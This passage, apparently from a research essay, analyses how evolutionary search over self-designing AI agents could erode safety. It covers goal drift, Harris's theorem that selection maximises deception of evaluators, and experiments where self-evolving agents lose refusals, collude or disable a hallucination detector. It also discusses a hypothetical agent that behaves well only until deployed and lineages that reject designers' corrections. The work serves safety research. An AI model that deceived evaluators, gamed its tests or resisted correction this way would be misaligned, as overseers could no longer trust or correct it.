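William Muir had begun a different kind of selection in 1982. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed each family of hens together, then kept or rejected the whole family. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as for unselected hens living alone, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. When the later commercial line was tested in 12-bird cages, 89% of its hens died, compared with 20% of Muir's. *Multilevel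 Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that the group selection was for survival as well as egg production, so the fall in deaths was not purely a by-product of selecting for eggs.

In the interview in Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), Muir says that the company tested its hens in individual cages. The introduction gives a popular version of the story instead, in which Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, who turned out to be the biggest bully. The commercial line became more dangerous to its cage mates even though a hen tested alone has no other hens to bully. In a shared cage, selecting for egg count would reward bullying directly, because a bully raises her own count by suppressing her neighbours' laying.

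Developers who score AI agents one at a time and then deploy many of them together face much the same problem as the company. Testing the agents in groups might reveal it, as it did with the hens, but only for effects the test measures.

### Changed goals and changed readings

A mutation can make a system's internal goal diverge from the intended goal without changing the part of the program that states the goal. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gradual change in an agent that learns. In motivation drift, the agent comes to want something different, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the description of what the agent wants stays the same, but the agent interprets it differently. Their example is a person who decides that cows count as pets and should have the same protection.

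Both kinds of change can occur along a lineage. If a descendant of P aims for bare floors instead of dealing with waste paper, its motivation has changed. Controller E kept the same goal, but its altered recogniser changed how it interpreted that goal. The interpretation of the handwriting constraint could also change. Its text might still require the robot to ask before discarding handwriting, while a new recogniser classifies signatures as printed decoration. Comparing the constraint's text across generations would not reveal this change.

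Herd and colleagues argue that writing a goal into a system and preventing anything from altering it, the obvious defence against motivation drift, makes representation drift more dangerous. The designers then have to specify a goal that will still mean the right thing after the system's understanding of the world has changed. They cite an agent built to maximise diamonds, defined as carbon atoms with four bonds. After the agent learns about quarks, it may no longer know which things in its new picture of the world are carbon atoms.

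People seem to cope better with such changes because their goals are less rigid. Someone who helps the poor out of religious faith may continue after losing that faith, because they have come to value helping for its own sake. Herd and colleagues suggest that this spreading of value from one goal to another protects people from representation drift. It also allows their motivations to drift, so designers who block one kind of drift may increase the risk of the other.

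Herd and colleagues also describe two deliberate kinds of change. In motivation hacking, an agent edits its own motivations so that they are easier to satisfy. In representation hacking, it changes its picture of the world so that its goals appear to be met. For example, an agent that values rabbits might fill a simulation with them instead of looking after real ones. An agent that judges each plan by its present goals has a reason to reject motivation hacking, because changing those goals would leave them unmet. Herd and colleagues find this argument valid in the abstract but not entirely convincing, partly because predicting the full consequences of every action and line of thought could be too slow.

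The analysis concerns single agents that learn, so it gives no rates for a population. But it shows why the 1% in the worked examples should include every mutation that changes how the agent applies the constraint. Protecting the constraint's text eliminates only some of those mutations.

### Mutations written by a language model

Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that biological mutations are small, random and approximately reversible, whereas an AI system might design a descendant that has little in common with it. A language model can make large edits, and it makes them for a purpose. The Price equation still holds because it does not depend on where changes come from, but the size of the mutation term, and even its sign, may differ.

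A language model could read the handwriting constraint, understand its purpose and restore it when an earlier edit has broken it. If each generation broke 1% of working constraints and repaired 10% of broken ones, about 91% of agents would have a working constraint in the long run, even if it had no effect on the score. The third premise is therefore more likely to hold here than in any of the examples with random mutation.

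But the model usually makes its edits to raise the score. If it infers that asking a person takes time, it may deliberately remove the constraint. If it did so in 10% of its edits, only 35% of lineages would still have the constraint after ten generations, slightly fewer than remained after 100 generations of random mutation. The 10% rate is invented, and researchers have only begun to measure drift in language-model agents.

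The model's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If one model writes all the edits and misinterprets a constraint, it can break that constraint in many lineages. Comparing lineages would then reveal less than it would with random mutations, because every lineage might contain the same error.

The calculation of how fast a favoured variant spreads applies once the variant exists, regardless of how it arose. Chance fixation also applies, and probably matters more than in most of biology, because testing agents is expensive and populations are small. The exact 20% equilibrium and the error threshold are less reliable because they assume a constant rate of damage, while a hyperagent can rewrite the procedure that produces its mutations. Harris does not expect self-designing systems to settle into a steady state.

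Survival of the flattest applies more loosely when a language model edits the programs. A large rewrite can take a program far from its parent's design, so the flatness of the fitness landscape near the parent may matter little. But a program that the model can edit without breaking will still leave more working descendants than one it keeps breaking. The Huxley-Gödel Machine strengthens this effect because it chooses parents by how well their descendants score. If a strict safety constraint makes a program harder to edit successfully, this method could select against the constraint even when it doesn't lower the agent's own score.

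## Systems that design their own successors

The fourth premise of the fixed-goal argument is that the first three still hold when systems design their own successors. The usual argument for this premise is that a system with a goal has a reason to pass that goal on. Kenneth Harris of University College London models programs that each run and produce a successor, and derives mathematically which lineages come to dominate. He does not assume that the programs have reasons for what they do.

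### A one-way tree of programs

Harris arranges all possible programs on an infinite tree, and the population starts from a single program at the root. Each program produces successors with probabilities that depend only on the program and the computer it runs on. No line of descent returns to an earlier program, so the population is not guaranteed to settle into a steady balance.

People control only how much computing each program receives for its successors. They can refuse to run a successor, but they cannot decide what a program proposes. The score in this model is therefore a growth factor. A program with a score of 1.2 leaves 1.2 successors for each copy of itself, and one with a score of 0 leaves none. People can set the score with an automatic test or by their own judgement.

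### Why a lineage's future outweighs its present score

Suppose lineage X grows by 20% in its first generation and then stays the same size, while lineage Y doesn't grow in its first generation but grows by 10% in every later one. X is larger for two generations, and Y overtakes it in the third. After 50 generations, X is 1.2 times its original size and Y is about 107 times its original size (1.1^49).

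Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent. If a lineage starts from one program and has size Z(s) after s generations, its exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases. After 50 generations, Z(s)^(1/s) is 1.004 for X and 1.098 for Y. It tends towards 1.0 for X and 1.1 for Y, and X's good start has no effect on its exponent.

The exponent is also the geometric mean, over generations, of the lineage's average score. A few very successful programs can make up for many failures in the same generation, but not for a generation in which every member scores zero, because that ends the lineage. Some lineages have no exponent because their growth alternates between fast and slow for longer and longer periods. For these, Harris uses upper and lower limits.

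A lineage with a higher exponent than the rest of the population eventually takes over. The exponent can stay the same or fall from parent to offspring, but it can never rise, because the parent's exponent already reflects its best line of descendants. In one of Harris's examples, the root scores 1 and every program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. The first step changes the score by 0.5, the next by 0.25, and so on. A program that starts with the worse step scores 0.5, and none of its descendants can ever reach 1.0, while the best line approaches 2. Every lineage that takes a wrong step eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

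This makes the goals of a future population hard to predict from present scores. If X descends from P, which wants waste paper in the bin, and Y descends from Q, which wants bare floors, a designer who compares them after one generation will see P's lineage ahead. Judging parents by their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, would help the designer identify Y's lineage as the more productive one, but it would not reveal that Y has the wrong goal.

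### Why the score can fall

Selection can only choose among the available programs. If every program proposes a single successor that scores 10% lower, the scores run 1.0, 0.9, 0.81 and so on towards zero, and people have nothing better to fund. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI system to design successors less capable than itself, but his model does not rule it out. A temporary fall in performance may also be a necessary step towards a better design, as it was for two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

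To prevent a permanent decline, Harris first considers requiring every program to have at least some fixed probability η, greater than zero, of producing a successor that scores no worse than itself. He calls this condition η-preservation. A program could meet it by sometimes proposing itself as its successor. Under this condition, the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the best reachable score.

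This guarantee is weak. If η is 10% and the best reachable score is 2, the floor is only 0.2, because the condition protects a tenth of the offspring in each generation, then a tenth of their offspring. The average score may also rise and fall indefinitely.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same score and produces only more locked copies. A program that scores 1.9 can still lose up to 90% of its offspring to other designs, but only in the step that creates the first locked copies. After that, the locked copies multiply by the full 1.9 in each generation.

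### Why locking leads to the best reachable score

Harris proves that if η-locking holds and scores have an upper limit, the average score converges to the best reachable score, and almost the whole population ends up scoring close to it. The proof divides the population into two groups and compares how fast they grow.

If η = 10% and the best reachable score is 2, we can choose a threshold between 1.8 and 2, such as 1.9. The first group then contains every locked copy that scores above 1.9, and the second contains all other programs.

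Since programs can score arbitrarily close to 2, the search must eventually reach one that scores above 1.9, for example 1.95. Its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation, and all their offspring stay in the first group.

The second group grows more slowly, multiplying by at most 1.9 per generation. A member that scores 1.9 or less leaves at most 1.9 successors. An unlocked member that scores more than 1.9 may leave as many as 2, but at least 10% of those are locked copies, which belong to the first group, so it adds at most 1.8 to the second. The first group's share of the population therefore tends to 100%. The same argument works for any threshold just below 2, so the average score tends to 2.

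The theorem sets no time limit. If the search can reach a good program only through an extremely unlikely series of steps, its descendants may need a very long time to take over. "Best reachable" means the best score that descendants of this root can attain, which may be well below the best possible for any program.

The upper limit on scores is necessary. Suppose that 10% of each new record holder's offspring are locked copies, 10% are successors with a vastly higher score, and 80% are programs that score zero. If the records rise fast enough, each record holder's offspring far outnumber those of all earlier programs. About 80% of the population then scores zero in every generation, even though the average score grows without limit.

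Locking also prevents random damage to goals, because a locked copy inherits its parent's internal goal exactly, but this preserves wrong goals too. Suppose P and Q both produce locked copies. P's copies score 1.90, and Q's score 1.95 because they work faster. If they start in equal numbers, Q's copies outnumber P's by about 180 to one after 200 generations. Every surviving copy of P still has the goal of putting waste paper in the bin, but these copies make up less than 1% of the population.

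### What the best score is worth

Harris defines a program's utility as how much good it does for people, and assumes that a population's utility is the sum of its members' contributions. Programs with the same score can differ in utility, so he uses the average utility at each score. If this average changes smoothly with the score and is bounded above and below, the population's expected utility converges to the average utility of programs with the best reachable score.

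That helps only if the highest-scoring systems are useful. Suppose average utility rises to 10 at a score of 1.8, then falls to 3 at a score of 2 because the last gains come from exploiting the evaluator. The theorem then guarantees that the population's average utility will end up at 3. Self-design therefore does not repair a faulty score, and locking can make the population converge on systems that exploit the fault.

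The result also fails if a single program can do unlimited harm. Harris gives the example of a utility that is minus infinity for any program with a score of zero. Even if the share of such programs in the population shrinks toward zero, the total is minus infinity as long as any remain.

A finite example shows the same problem. Suppose 1% of a population of 1,000 programs are dangerous at first, and this share halves in every generation. The search would still run about 20 dangerous programs on average (10 + 5 + 2.5 + ...). If one is enough to cause a catastrophe, the share falls too late to prevent it. In practice, a dangerous program might also score well. R, the agent that behaves well only until the team installs it, would be among the best scorers, so selection would not make it rarer.

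### When deception adds to the score

The theorem most directly relevant to safety is about programs that people judge. Harris treats the score as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluator. He assumes that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and that the two change independently from parent to successor. Under η-locking with bounded scores, selection then drives both parts to their highest reachable values.

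Suppose capability can add at most 1.5 to the score and deception at most 0.3, so the highest possible score is 1.8. The earlier theorem shows that the population's average score reaches 1.8. This can happen only if nearly all members are close to the maximum on both capability and deception, so both parts must reach their maximum.

Selection therefore still favours deception once programs are capable. Among programs that already have the full 1.5 for capability, deceptive ones score 1.8 and leave 20% more successors. If they start as one in 1,000, they make up half the population after about 38 generations.

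The result depends heavily on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. Suppose deception takes up computing that a program could have used for the task. If each point gained by deceiving reduces capability by two points, the highest-scoring program does not deceive at all, but if the reduction is only half a point, deception still raises the score. A ceiling on the score also changes the result, because an agent that honestly solves every task on a benchmark cannot raise its score by deceiving. However, that agent also has no advantage over a deceptive one with the same perfect score.

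The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects to treating deception in language models as though it evolved to benefit them. Genes have "interests" because their future numbers depend on what they do, but he argues that a deployed language model's propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This objection is reasonable for ordinary chatbots. It does not apply to a search in which people's ratings decide which variants become parents, because a variant's propagation then depends on what people believe about it. A variant does not need interests of its own for this to happen, and neither does any program in Harris's model.

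Simulations by Eicher (2026) suggest that deceptive beliefs could become fixed in a population even when tests were fairly accurate, with results that had a correlation of 0.8 with true value, though outcomes varied. Deception fell significantly, with no loss of alignment, only when Eicher combined evaluators that improved, tests that adapted, and mutation. This is some evidence against setting the test in advance and never changing it.

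### Would automatic scoring help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. If no person's opinion affects the score, deceiving people does not raise it, so selection no longer favours deception for its own sake. He concedes that programs could still exploit the test, and his theorem applies to this case too. If exploiting the test adds to the score independently of capability, selection maximises both capability and exploitation.

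The change would still help, because a program that is good at misleading its evaluators may also mislead whoever supervises it later, whereas a program that exploits a rounding error in a simulator does not learn to manipulate people. But exploiting an automatic test can deceive people indirectly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, an agent that had disabled the detector for invented tool use received a high automatic score, and anyone who trusted that score would have thought the problem was solved.

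Human judgement is also hard to keep out of the score. Developers often use a language model as an automatic judge, and a model trained on people's preferences may reward the same confident wording that persuades people. People also stop runs that look wrong and discard variants they distrust. These decisions affect which programs get computing power, so they are part of the score in Harris's sense even if the official score comes from a benchmark.

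His suggestion conflicts with Lehman's proposal to let people do some of the selecting during the run. Lehman wanted people involved because they notice harms that a written score leaves out. Whether fooled judges or an incomplete score is the greater danger probably depends on what the search is evolving. People are much harder to fool when they watch a virtual creature fall over than when they read an agent's account of its own work. For goals such as honesty or helpfulness, designers may have no objective test to use instead of human judgment.

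### What the model leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they cannot change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. The model therefore does not cover a program that detects people rewarding honesty and adjusts its successors to appear honest, or two lineages that cooperate to raise each other's scores.

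The tree also rules out merging code from different lineages or reusing part of an earlier system. Group-Evolving Agents share discoveries between branches, so a goal or an exploit that arose in one branch could spread to others even if its original lineage didn't take over. The model does cover hyperagents' ability to rewrite their own improvement procedure, because each program on the tree can have its own way of producing successors.

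The equations track exact shares of the population and leave out chance, which matters in small searches. If η is 1% and the population has 20 agents, each generation has about an 18% chance of producing any locked copies, which might then fail to reproduce.

All programs in the model also reproduce at the same time. In reality, one system might design a successor in an hour and another in a week. According to *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024), selection in a growing population favours earlier reproduction, which tends to reduce a lineage's ability to adapt to new challenges. A company that rapidly expands its computing might therefore favour systems that produce quick improvements over systems that take longer to check their successors.

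### Selection for the ability to evolve

A lineage's exponent depends partly on how its members vary. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation evolvability. *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* counts one of two equally fit individuals as more evolvable if its best child is likely to be fitter than the other's best child.

It is not obvious that selection can favour such a trait, because natural selection cannot reward a structure for benefits it has not yet produced. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) explains this difficulty and proposes a solution that compares evolution to a learning system. A learner that has seen enough examples can handle new ones if they resemble the old, and past selection can likewise shape an organism so that its future mutations are more often useful.

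Bacteria provide direct evidence that a less fit lineage can eventually outcompete a fitter one. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived bacteria frozen at generation 500 of a long-running experiment. They compared two strains whose mutations later took over the population with two whose mutations died out. At generation 500, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. Had that gap stayed constant, the eventual winners would have gone extinct within about 350 more generations.

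To find out whether the winners had just been lucky, Woods and colleagues restarted evolution ten times from each of the four strains and let it run for 883 generations. On average, the descendants of the eventual winners were about 2.1% fitter than the descendants of the losers. Mutations in a gene called *spoT* partly explained the difference. They appeared in six of the 20 replays that began with winners and in none of the 20 that began with losers. One such mutation gave a large benefit in a winning strain but no significant benefit in a losing one, because an early improvement in the losers kept them from benefiting from this better one.

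In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey selected whole lineages of bacteria for their ability to change. Each lineage had to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between a form that builds a mat and a form that colonises the mat without building it. If a lineage failed to switch in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one that had succeeded. In one of the four populations, a lineage evolved a short repeated sequence in a single gene that made mutations there about 10,000 times more frequent. These mutations switched the bacteria back and forth between the two forms, and extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. Two other populations evolved mutation rates more than 300 times higher across the whole genome, and the fourth suffered a mass extinction.

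Selection does not always favor long-term adaptation. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates. The rates fell far below the one that produced the fittest populations in the long run. When organisms that could not mutate competed directly against organisms with the best long-term rate, the non-mutating organisms took over in all 50 trials, each time in fewer than 40 generations. They won because most harmful mutations do their damage immediately, while useful ones may take a long time to bring benefits. Near-optimal rates did evolve when the organisms could improve without first passing through much worse designs.

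Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman (2017), in *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination*, found that populations at equilibrium generally tend to evolve more faithful copying. When selection is constant and a population has already adapted to it, further variation does more harm than good. An unchanging score is a form of constant selection, so a search that has stopped improving may start to favour systems that copy themselves more exactly, much as locked copies take over in Harris's model.

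### When a lineage protects its own goal

Selection on how lineages vary could favour systems that protect their internal goals. Suppose each program in a lineage produces 1.10 successors on average, but 5% of each generation lose the goal, perform badly and leave no descendants. The lineage then grows by a factor of 1.045 per generation. A rival lineage uses 3% of its computing to check that each successor still has its parent's goal. This reduces the number of successors by 3% but prevents the losses, so the rival grows by a factor of 1.067 per generation and outnumbers the first lineage by about eight to one after 100 generations.

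This partly supports the fourth premise, because it means goals can survive self-design without outside protection. But they survive this way only if losing them lowers the score. If successors with a changed goal scored just as well, the check would be a disadvantage with no benefit, and the lineage without it would be ahead by about 21 to one after 100 generations.

Selection may also start to favor faithful copying only after the goal has drifted from the intended one. While large improvements remain available, a lineage that accepts almost any useful change can outgrow one that rejects every change affecting its goal, so faithful copying becomes an advantage mainly once improvement slows. This is an extrapolation from bacteria and simple digital organisms, which have no goals in the relevant sense. A capable AI system could behave differently, because it could foresee the benefits of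 preserving its goal and start checking its successors before selection favored doing so.

A check of this kind compares a successor with its parent rather than with what the designers intended, so it would help P's lineage but could help R's just as much. A successor that kept R's goal of reaching the charging dock but no longer waited until after the test would head there during the test and score nothing, so R's lineage would also benefit from catching such errors. If the team later discovered the problem and tried to give R's descendants the intended goal, the check would reject the correction as an error.

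## Experiments on drift in self-evolving language-model agents

The rates at which mutations broke P's handwriting constraint were invented, but since 2025 several groups have measured how safe behaviour changes in self-evolving agents, which alter their own weights, memory, tools or workflow based on experience. Most of these experiments follow an agent through repeated updates without choosing among competing variants. They therefore help to estimate the Price equation's mutation term, which is the change from one version of an agent to the next. They provide little evidence about the selection term, which is the covariance between safe behaviour and number of offspring.

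### Agents that update themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful side effects when agents improve themselves by changing their model weights, memory, tools or workflow.

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested systems that write their own training tasks and learn from solving them. Every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe on standard sets of harmful requests. When they trained two models with seven billion parameters for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, safety fell gradually. Safety could decline even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

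An agent's memory can change its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote notes on the strategies that had helped. Without these notes, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%, so it had probably been following old strategies too readily. But the agent without notes also had a shorter prompt, so the drop in refusals could be due to the content of the notes or to the effect of any long prompt about coding.

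An agent in a simulated customer-service job changed suddenly. It served customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A constant 1% chance of damage per generation would be a poor model of this agent.

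Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented work histories in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. The models acted against the interests of users or companies in 71.8% of cases on average, and in no cases without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the result shows how much harm bad memories can do but not how often an agent would form such memories.

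The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, an agent might write a tool for something harmless, such as unpacking an archive. In the second, reusing the tool could be dangerous, for example because the archive contained a file path leading outside the chosen folder. Eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, averaging 65.5%. This is a high rate of careless programming, but the experiment did not test the same models without a stored tool, so it does not show that keeping tools made them less safe.

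In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied a milder kind of drift. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool. A record of its choices and rewards stayed in its prompt. After five rounds, the version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, went from using the tool on 57.3% of hard problems to 17.2%. Its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

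Han and colleagues describe this as a shift towards self-interested behaviour, but the agent ended up worse off under their own reward scheme. Skipping the tool saved 0.5 units, and solving a hard problem earned 5. The agent therefore saved about 0.20 units per hard problem (0.5 × 0.401) and lost about 0.70 (5 × 0.14). It had learned to skip the tool, which was right for easy problems, and did the same on hard ones. Evolutionary search could correct this kind of drift if its score included hard problems, because it would tend to remove such an agent.

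### A search that keeps the best workflow

The fourth route in Shao and colleagues' study comes closest to evolutionary search. They used AFlow, a program that leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for better workflows, the sequences of steps in which an agent calls its language model. AFlow started with a workflow that made one call to write an answer. Over 20 iterations, it altered earlier workflows and scored the new versions on programming problems, and the researchers took the best one.

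The original workflow refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code, and the winning workflow refused 5.6%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Yet the winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers independently and had a model choose among them. When a request was harmful, the model sometimes chose a complete malicious program over a harmless simulation because the program was more detailed.

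A simple calculation shows how this could remove most refusals. If each of the three responses had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always chose an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three responses were refusals, which is 4.8% of the time (0.363³). This is close to the observed 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck, because three responses from the same model to the same request are unlikely to be independent. Still, the calculation shows that a sensible way to improve coding can weaken a safeguard without changing the model.

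The programming score did not measure how a workflow handled harmful requests, just as egg counts from single cages did not measure how a hen treated her neighbours. In the workflow study, however, the researchers examined only one winner of one short search. They did not compare it with workflows that had changed as many times but survived by chance, so the result does not show how much selection contributed.

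### Behaviour that spreads by imitation

Han and colleagues also ran experiments with groups of eight agents. In one game, each agent decided whether to collude. If at least four colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If fewer did, it shrank by 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. After each of three rounds, every agent saw what the others had done and earned.

Untrained agents initially chose to collude in 76.8% of their decisions. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and to 35.7% with GRPO. Collusion then increased again. In one group trained with GRPO, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

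The payoffs help explain this reversal. An agent gains on average by colluding when the chance of reaching the threshold is above 50%. If each of its seven companions colludes independently with probability 35.7%, the chance that at least three collude is about 48%. The training had therefore left the group very near the break-even point, where a lucky first round could make collusion profitable for everyone. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion declined, in many cases almost to zero.

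Successful behaviour spread through these groups much as a favoured variant spreads through a population. But the agents changed their behaviour by reading about one another, and none of them reproduced or disappeared after doing badly. The experiments also lasted only three rounds, so they provide little evidence about what would happen over hundreds of generations.

In another group experiment, eight agents bargained for six rounds over a shared number, with some assigned to raise it and the rest to lower it. Untrained agents increasingly proposed changes that contradicted their roles. Agents trained with DPO to keep to their roles committed few violations in any round. Initial training can therefore hold up under at least a short period of social pressure.

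### Was self-evolution the cause?

The same agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so a fall in safety after an update does not prove that the update caused it. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by pairing each self-evolving agent with a copy that could not change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user whose emails, finances, health records and other data filled 89 files. Depending on the experiment, a self-evolving agent could change its instructions, memory or reusable tools, but not its model's weights.

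Each of the 48 task sequences had five ordinary tasks that encouraged the agent to update itself, followed by five safety tests with updates switched off. Every safety test had a safe solution. In one case, an agent changed a tool to hide sensitive information only on request instead of by default. This could be convenient for one task but expose private records in the next.

Across three language models, the self-evolving agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their unchanging copies. The self-evolving agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the copies failed none. The copies' lack of failures partly reflects the test design, because Das and colleagues revised each test up to five times, looking for versions on which the self-evolving agent failed and its copy stayed safe.

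A search of this kind could find a large difference between two identical agents. If each agent independently fails a quarter of the time, the first fails while the second stays safe in 18.75% of trials, and this happens at least once in six versions of a test about 71% of the time. Chance probably explains much less than this, because real failures are partly consistent and a language model also had to judge that an earlier update had contributed to each one. But choosing tests by their results still exaggerates the difference, just as choosing the highest of many scores favors lucky errors.

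Counting all the versions tried gives a fairer comparison. Self-evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and their copies failed 833 (24.3%). Only the self-evolving agent failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242. This is reasonable evidence that the updates did some harm, though the search was still looking for cases where only the self-evolving agent failed, and versions of the same test are not independent experiments.

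Das and colleagues caution that the trajectories they found may not represent all possible ones. Their comparison can also link failures only to self-evolution as a whole. To attribute a failure to a particular tool or memory, they would need to test an otherwise identical agent without it. The experiment does not test selection among agents, because each agent had only one line of updates and no competitors.

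### The Goal Drift Index

If designers could measure drift after every update, they could stop before it went too far. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, proposed a Goal Drift Index for this purpose. It compares a system's current answer with its original one and adds up four kinds of difference:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × structure + 0.29 × distribution

To measure a change in meaning, the method represents each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which ranges from 0 for identical embeddings to 1 for opposite ones. The vocabulary term uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each word or word fragment appears. The structure term averages the proportional changes in features such as length and number of lines, each capped at 1. The distribution term measures how far recent embeddings as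 a group have moved from the original group. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the terms' weights to human judgements of drift in a small calibration set and used 0.44 as the critical threshold.

The test of the method used Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, mathematics and truthfulness. The model revised its work for up to 20 cycles. Average quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three. The system broke no explicit constraints in programming or mathematics but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, even though the average index for those tasks was well below the threshold. More than half of these violations were fabrications.

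The index measures changes in text, which can be a poor guide to changes in goals. If P's instructions changed from "throw the contract away only if the owner agrees" to "throw the contract away even if the owner disagrees", the index would be only about 0.04, using invented but plausible differences of 0.025 for meaning and 0.05 for each of the other terms. If P instead wrote a fuller, more helpful report that was twice as long, differences of 0.2 for meaning, 0.5 for vocabulary, 1 for structure and 0.4 for distribution would give 0.46, which would stop the process. Agents P and Q could write identical reports throughout testing and get an index of zero, despite having different goals.

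Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot detect a fault in the system it uses as its starting point. They did not run the same tasks without monitoring, so the experiment does not show that the safeguards reduced drift. The paper reports that 173 of the 189 tasks converged (91.5%), but elsewhere it gives the figure as 27.5%. The system repeatedly revised its own answers and had no competing variants, so the low index values provide little evidence about evolutionary search.

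### The claim that drift is inevitable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim than the experiments above could support. They argue that a society of AI agents faces a trilemma: it can have at most two of continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from outside correction, and unchanging safety.

The paper's model represents safety as an ideal distribution over everything a system might write. In each round, the agents produce a finite number of examples, possibly filter them by their own standards, and train only on what remains. Because the agents are isolated, their next state depends on the ideal distribution only through their current state. A theorem in information theory then implies that the agents' information about the ideal can never increase.

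To argue that safety declines, Wang and colleagues also assume what they call locality of maintenance. Under this assumption, if no example in a round resembles some safe behaviour, training on that round's examples will on average make the behaviour less likely. If the agents produce 1,000 examples in each round and a safe response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each example, it will be missing from about 37% of rounds (0.999^1,000). A response with a 1% chance will almost never be missing, so the danger is greatest for safe behaviour that is important but rarely needed.

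This argument does not show that decline is inevitable, because information that cannot increase may stay constant, and the assumption covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. When a rare response appears, training on it may make it more common. If training only copied the frequencies in the examples, the average frequency would stay the same, and the behaviour would disappear only by chance, as a trait with no effect on reproduction can in a small population. Wang and colleagues' formal conclusion is also weaker than the word "impossible" implies, since it describes a typical outcome once parts of the safe behaviour have become rare.

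Wang and colleagues also ran two systems based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds, one updating its weights by reinforcement learning and the other accumulating memories. Both became easier to provoke into harmful answers and less truthful. In the reinforcement-learning system, average harmfulness under adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The memory system became harmful more slowly but lost truthfulness faster. These results are consistent with the theory, but the experiment had no matching systems that received outside correction, so it cannot show that isolation caused the decline. The researchers also give examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including an invented religion called Crustafarianism, but these posts were hand-picked and cannot establish a trend.

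The trilemma applies only partly to evolutionary search. An external evaluator can break the isolation by favouring safe variants, but it preserves only the behaviour that affects its scores. If a fixed score came from rooms without handwriting, P's handwriting constraint would remain as isolated as before. The Darwin Gödel Machine also doesn't fit the model's assumptions about training, because it never retrains its language model.

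In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent keeps it for longer, applies it more widely or gives it more authority than was originally justified. This fits the evidence better than the stronger claim that decline is inevitable. The experiments show that ordinary updates can damage safe behaviour, but the researchers often chose tasks likely to expose the damage, so the failure rates cannot be generalised to all agents. Chen and colleagues also suggest that selection might cause drift because a search can keep an update that worked locally without evidence that it is safe to reuse elsewhere. They do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

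### An experiment that would isolate selection

The table compares the designs. "Inheritance" here includes anything an agent passes on to its own later versions.

| Experiment | Length | Population | Inheritance | Selection among variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, weights | Up to 200 tracked training steps | No | Weights | No |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | 3 or 100 rounds | No | Memory | No |
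| Shao and colleagues, tools | 2 tasks | No | Stored tools | No |
| Shao and colleagues, workflow | 20 iterations | Competing workflows | Workflow code | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, tool use | 5 rounds | No | Record of rewards | No |
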